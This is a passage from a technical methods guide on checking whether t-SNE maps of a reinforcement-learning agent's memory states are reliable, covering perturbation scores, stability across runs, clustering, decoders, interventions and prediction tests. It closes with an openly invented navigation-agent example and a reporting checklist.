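Here only the dot of state $i$ can move, and $e$ takes both directions along each of the first three principal components. The singularity score is $1/\lambda_{\min}(H_i)$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the dot's position and $\lambda_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue. If this eigenvalue is close to zero, the loss is almost flat in some direction, so a tiny change in the memory state can move the dot a long way. High singularity scores scattered throughout the groups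 suggest that the perplexity is too low.

In one test, the researchers mixed 2,000 photographs of objects and animals with 1,000 pictures of textures that the image network had not been trained on. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside tight groups of deer, trucks and cars. The perturbation score identified them with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.75 in three selected groups, where guessing gives 0.5. Two standard methods for detecting unfamiliar data scored 0.70 and 0.41. So the score helps find misplaced states but would miss many. In another test, t-SNE split a rolled-up sheet of points in two, and the high perturbation scores lay exactly along the split. Two other methods marked most of the sheet as unreliable, and a third, based on resampling, marked the split and both ends.

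The exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, so scoring 5,000 memory states would take about 49 hours. Approximations and a preliminary selection of suspicious points reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 39 minutes for all 5,000. Singularity scores for the same points took 16 seconds in total.

The method assumes that adding one state hardly moves the other dots. Across four kinds of data, adding or removing one point changed the map by 3% to 7%. But the assumption fails in the example from Bergam and colleagues, where one central point made two groups disappear. The nudges also follow the directions in which the memory varies most, which may not be the ones that influence the agent's actions.

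If high-scoring states line the edges of a gap, the gap is poor evidence that the agent's memory has two separate modes. Low scores are less informative because the scoring method can miss distortions caused by the starting positions or other settings.

### Whether the same groups come back

Coordinates from different runs can't be compared directly, because the whole map may have rotated or its groups may have moved. But a researcher can count how often two memory states end up together:

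$$s_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of maps with } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same visible group}}{\text{number of maps that contain both}}$$

Five seeds, three perplexities and four selections of episodes, for example, give 60 maps, each of which should start from random positions. A program should outline the groups by a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can adjust the outlines to get the expected result.

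Each selection should leave out whole episodes, say a fifth of them. If it left out individual steps, most states would keep their neighbours in time, and the groups would look more stable than they are. The usual bootstrap draws episodes with replacement, so every state in an episode drawn twice has an exact copy as its nearest neighbour. The averages of $s_{ij}$ should include only pairs from different episodes, since consecutive states will nearly always stay together.

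The groups are stable if two points from the same visible group appear together in 95% of maps, and two points from different groups appear together in 5%. If two groups merge in half of the maps, the data don't support treating them as two strategies.

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, resampled the data, duplicated outliers or added noise. They made a new map each time and calculated how well it preserved the neighbours in the changed data. Across five data sets, t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, but its visible patterns could still change. In a set of 2,700 blood cells, adding duplicates of unusual cells equal to 2% of the data mixed one cell class into another on the map. Something similar could happen on an agent's map if an unusual situation lasted longer. In data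 from developing worms, a little noise made several separate paths collapse towards the centre.

Hasan and colleagues give no universal threshold for acceptable change, because how much is acceptable depends on the task. One way to judge an agent's $s_{ij}$ values is to compare them with those computed for artificial episodes that change at the same speed but contain no goals.

A stable map can still be wrong, since t-SNE's cost function distorts every run in the same way. If the groups reflect elapsed time instead of goals, they will also reappear in every selection of episodes. A method can easily gain stability by losing accuracy, and one that put every dot in the same place would be perfectly stable. In the worm data, duplicated outliers hardly affected a robust version of PCA, but it had lower trustworthiness and continuity than ordinary PCA.

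### Clustering the memory states without the map

Clustering the original vectors avoids t-SNE's distortions, but it can be difficult when the memory has many units, because the distances between vectors may all be nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues reduced their agents' features to two dimensions before clustering because they considered high-dimensional features hard to cluster directly.

Clustering can still work when the distances between pairs of states are nearly equal. In the earlier example, where only two of 128 units separated two situations, the squared distances varied from pair to pair by almost as much as the gap between the averages for same-situation and different-situation pairs. But k-means compares each state with the cluster centres, not with other states. The average squared distance is 128 to the state's own centre and 164 to the other one. The 126 irrelevant units add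 the same amount to both distances, so their variation cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference averages 36 with a standard deviation of 12, so about one state in 740 is closer to the wrong centre.

This calculation assumes that the program has already found the right centres. It may find others if something irrelevant, such as elapsed time, varies more. K-means also divides a single round cloud into as many clusters as the researcher requests. To find out whether two clusters with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$ are real, one can take memory states from the episodes set aside and calculate their position along the line between the centres:

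$$z = \frac{(x - c_1)^{\top}(c_2 - c_1)}{\|c_2 - c_1\|^2}$$

A state at the first centre has $z = 0$ and one at the second has $z = 1$. Two round, well-separated clusters give two peaks in the distribution of $z$ with a dip between them, while a single round cloud gives one peak. A dip can also appear when the memory follows a continuous path but passes quickly through the middle, so it is worth replaying those steps. A method that follows links between nearest neighbours is better suited to long, curved clusters.

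The next step is to compare these clusters with the visible groups on the map, using two fractions. The first is the fraction of pairs of states in the same visible group that are also in the same cluster. The second is the fraction of pairs in the same cluster that are also in the same visible group. Both are necessary, because putting all states in one cluster would make the first 100%. The adjusted Rand index combines this information and corrects for chance, so that random groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

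If the groups on the map differ from the clusters found in the original space, the researcher can no longer cite either as support for the other. Even the clusters from the original space could be wrong, since irrelevant units may dominate the distances. The researcher can use decoders and interventions to test each grouping separately.

### Testing the names and the agent's use of them

The researcher can check the third premise by running the decoder tests described earlier on the reserved episodes. They should settle on a name for each group before running the tests, and test rival labels, such as elapsed time or place, in the same way.

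To test the fourth premise, the intervention should change the memory in the way that distinguishes the groups, and its effect should be compared with that of a random change of the same size. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, a decoder can show whether the intervention changed the information at all.

### Predicting what the agent will do

A global explanation should help someone predict the agent's behaviour in situations the map did not include. This is called simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes predicting the output for an input shown with its explanation from predicting what the model will do after a known input changes. For a navigating agent, the corresponding tests would use new mazes and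 altered versions of familiar ones.

The researcher first has to turn the interpretation of the map into a rule that could be wrong. The claim that the agent has a "search mode" predicts nothing in particular, so the researcher could replace it with "until it has seen the goal, the agent takes the branch it has visited least", which predicts a choice at every junction. The rule should use facts about the situation, not the agent's memory state. The agent computes its action from that state, so a program with access to it could predict the action well even if the groups named on the map meant nothing.

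Accuracy alone can be high simply because one action is common, so what counts is the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations of language models with a difference of this kind. For an agent, a reasonable baseline is a simple program that predicts the next action from the current view and the previous action. It also helps to score only the steps where the agent has a real choice, such as junctions, and to calculate uncertainty from the number of episodes instead of the number of steps.

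The gain also depends on how predictable the agent already is. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to follow its own stated rules. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% for a predictor that had not seen the rules, which left less for the rules to add. So a small gain can mean either that the explanation is poor or that the agent is already easy to predict without it.

No published study appears to have tested whether people predict a recurrent agent's behaviour better when they can see a t-SNE map of its memory. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate clips, not to make predictions, and the pilot study by Takagi and colleagues tested summaries of agents' paths.

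Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that seeing one doesn't always improve people's understanding of an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen the agent responded to, some saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

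In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants watched an agent, predicted whether it would go up or down next, and separately rated how satisfied they were with the explanation. This design would be easy to adapt to maps by giving one group the map and another only recordings of the same episodes.

Such comparisons are uncommon. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning compared their explanations with those from another method. Using language models in place of human participants would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the models can make predictions without using the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped.

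### An illustrative navigation agent

This example, including its results, is invented to show how the checks fit together. An agent with 128 memory units explores random mazes with a camera. It has to find a key and then return to a door, and nothing on the screen shows whether it has the key. A researcher records 400 episodes, sets 100 aside, and maps 12,000 memory states, 40 from each of the other 300. The map shows three groups, which the researcher names "searching left", "searching right" and "returning to the door".

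| Check | Invented result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours from other episodes, compared at the same time step | The key still separates the states, and the direction of search separates them weakly | Elapsed time does not explain the "returning" group |
| Neighbours kept, $k=30$ | 31%, with 0.25% expected by chance | The map is usable, but its fine detail is unreliable |
| Perturbation scores | High along the gap between the two search groups | That gap may be an artefact |
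| 60 repeated maps | States from the two search groups share a group in 48% of maps, and "searching" and "returning" states do so in 3% | There is no stable division between left and right |
| Original vectors in the reserved episodes | A dip between "searching" and "returning", but none between left and right | Two groups remain |
| Decoders for "has the key" | 97% correct from memory, 63% from the current image | The agent remembers having the key |
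| Adding the difference between the two groups' average states before the agent has the key | The agent heads for the door in 68 of 100 trials, and in 9 of 100 with random vectors | The agent acts on this difference |

The researcher now states a rule: the agent takes the least visited branch until it has the key, then takes the shortest route it knows to the door. In the reserved episodes, the rule correctly predicts 78% of choices at junctions, while a program that uses only the current view and the previous action predicts 64%. In altered mazes with two doors, the rule predicts 60% and the program 62%.

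The map's three strategies have become two, and the evidence supports the rule only for mazes with one door. The researcher could look for a better rule by studying the mazes with two doors, but would then need new episodes to test it.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge an explanation based on a t-SNE map only if the paper includes:

- which vector the dots represent, from which layer, and at what point in training
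- the number of episodes and steps, how the researchers sampled them, and which situations are missing
- any scaling or PCA before t-SNE, the distance measure, the perplexity, the starting positions, the seed and the software
- every perplexity and label the researchers tried, including those that showed no clear groups
- the share of neighbours kept at several values of $k$, alongside trustworthiness and continuity
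- how often the groups came back with other seeds, perplexities and selections of episodes, and the rule for outlining them
- the result of clustering the original vectors, whether or not it agrees with the map
- scores for decoders on reserved episodes, with the same scores for raw observations and an untrained network
- the effect of each intervention and of a random change of the same size
- the exact rule tested, its accuracy in new and altered situations, and the accuracy of the baseline
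- the recorded memory states with their episode and step numbers, so that others can redraw the map
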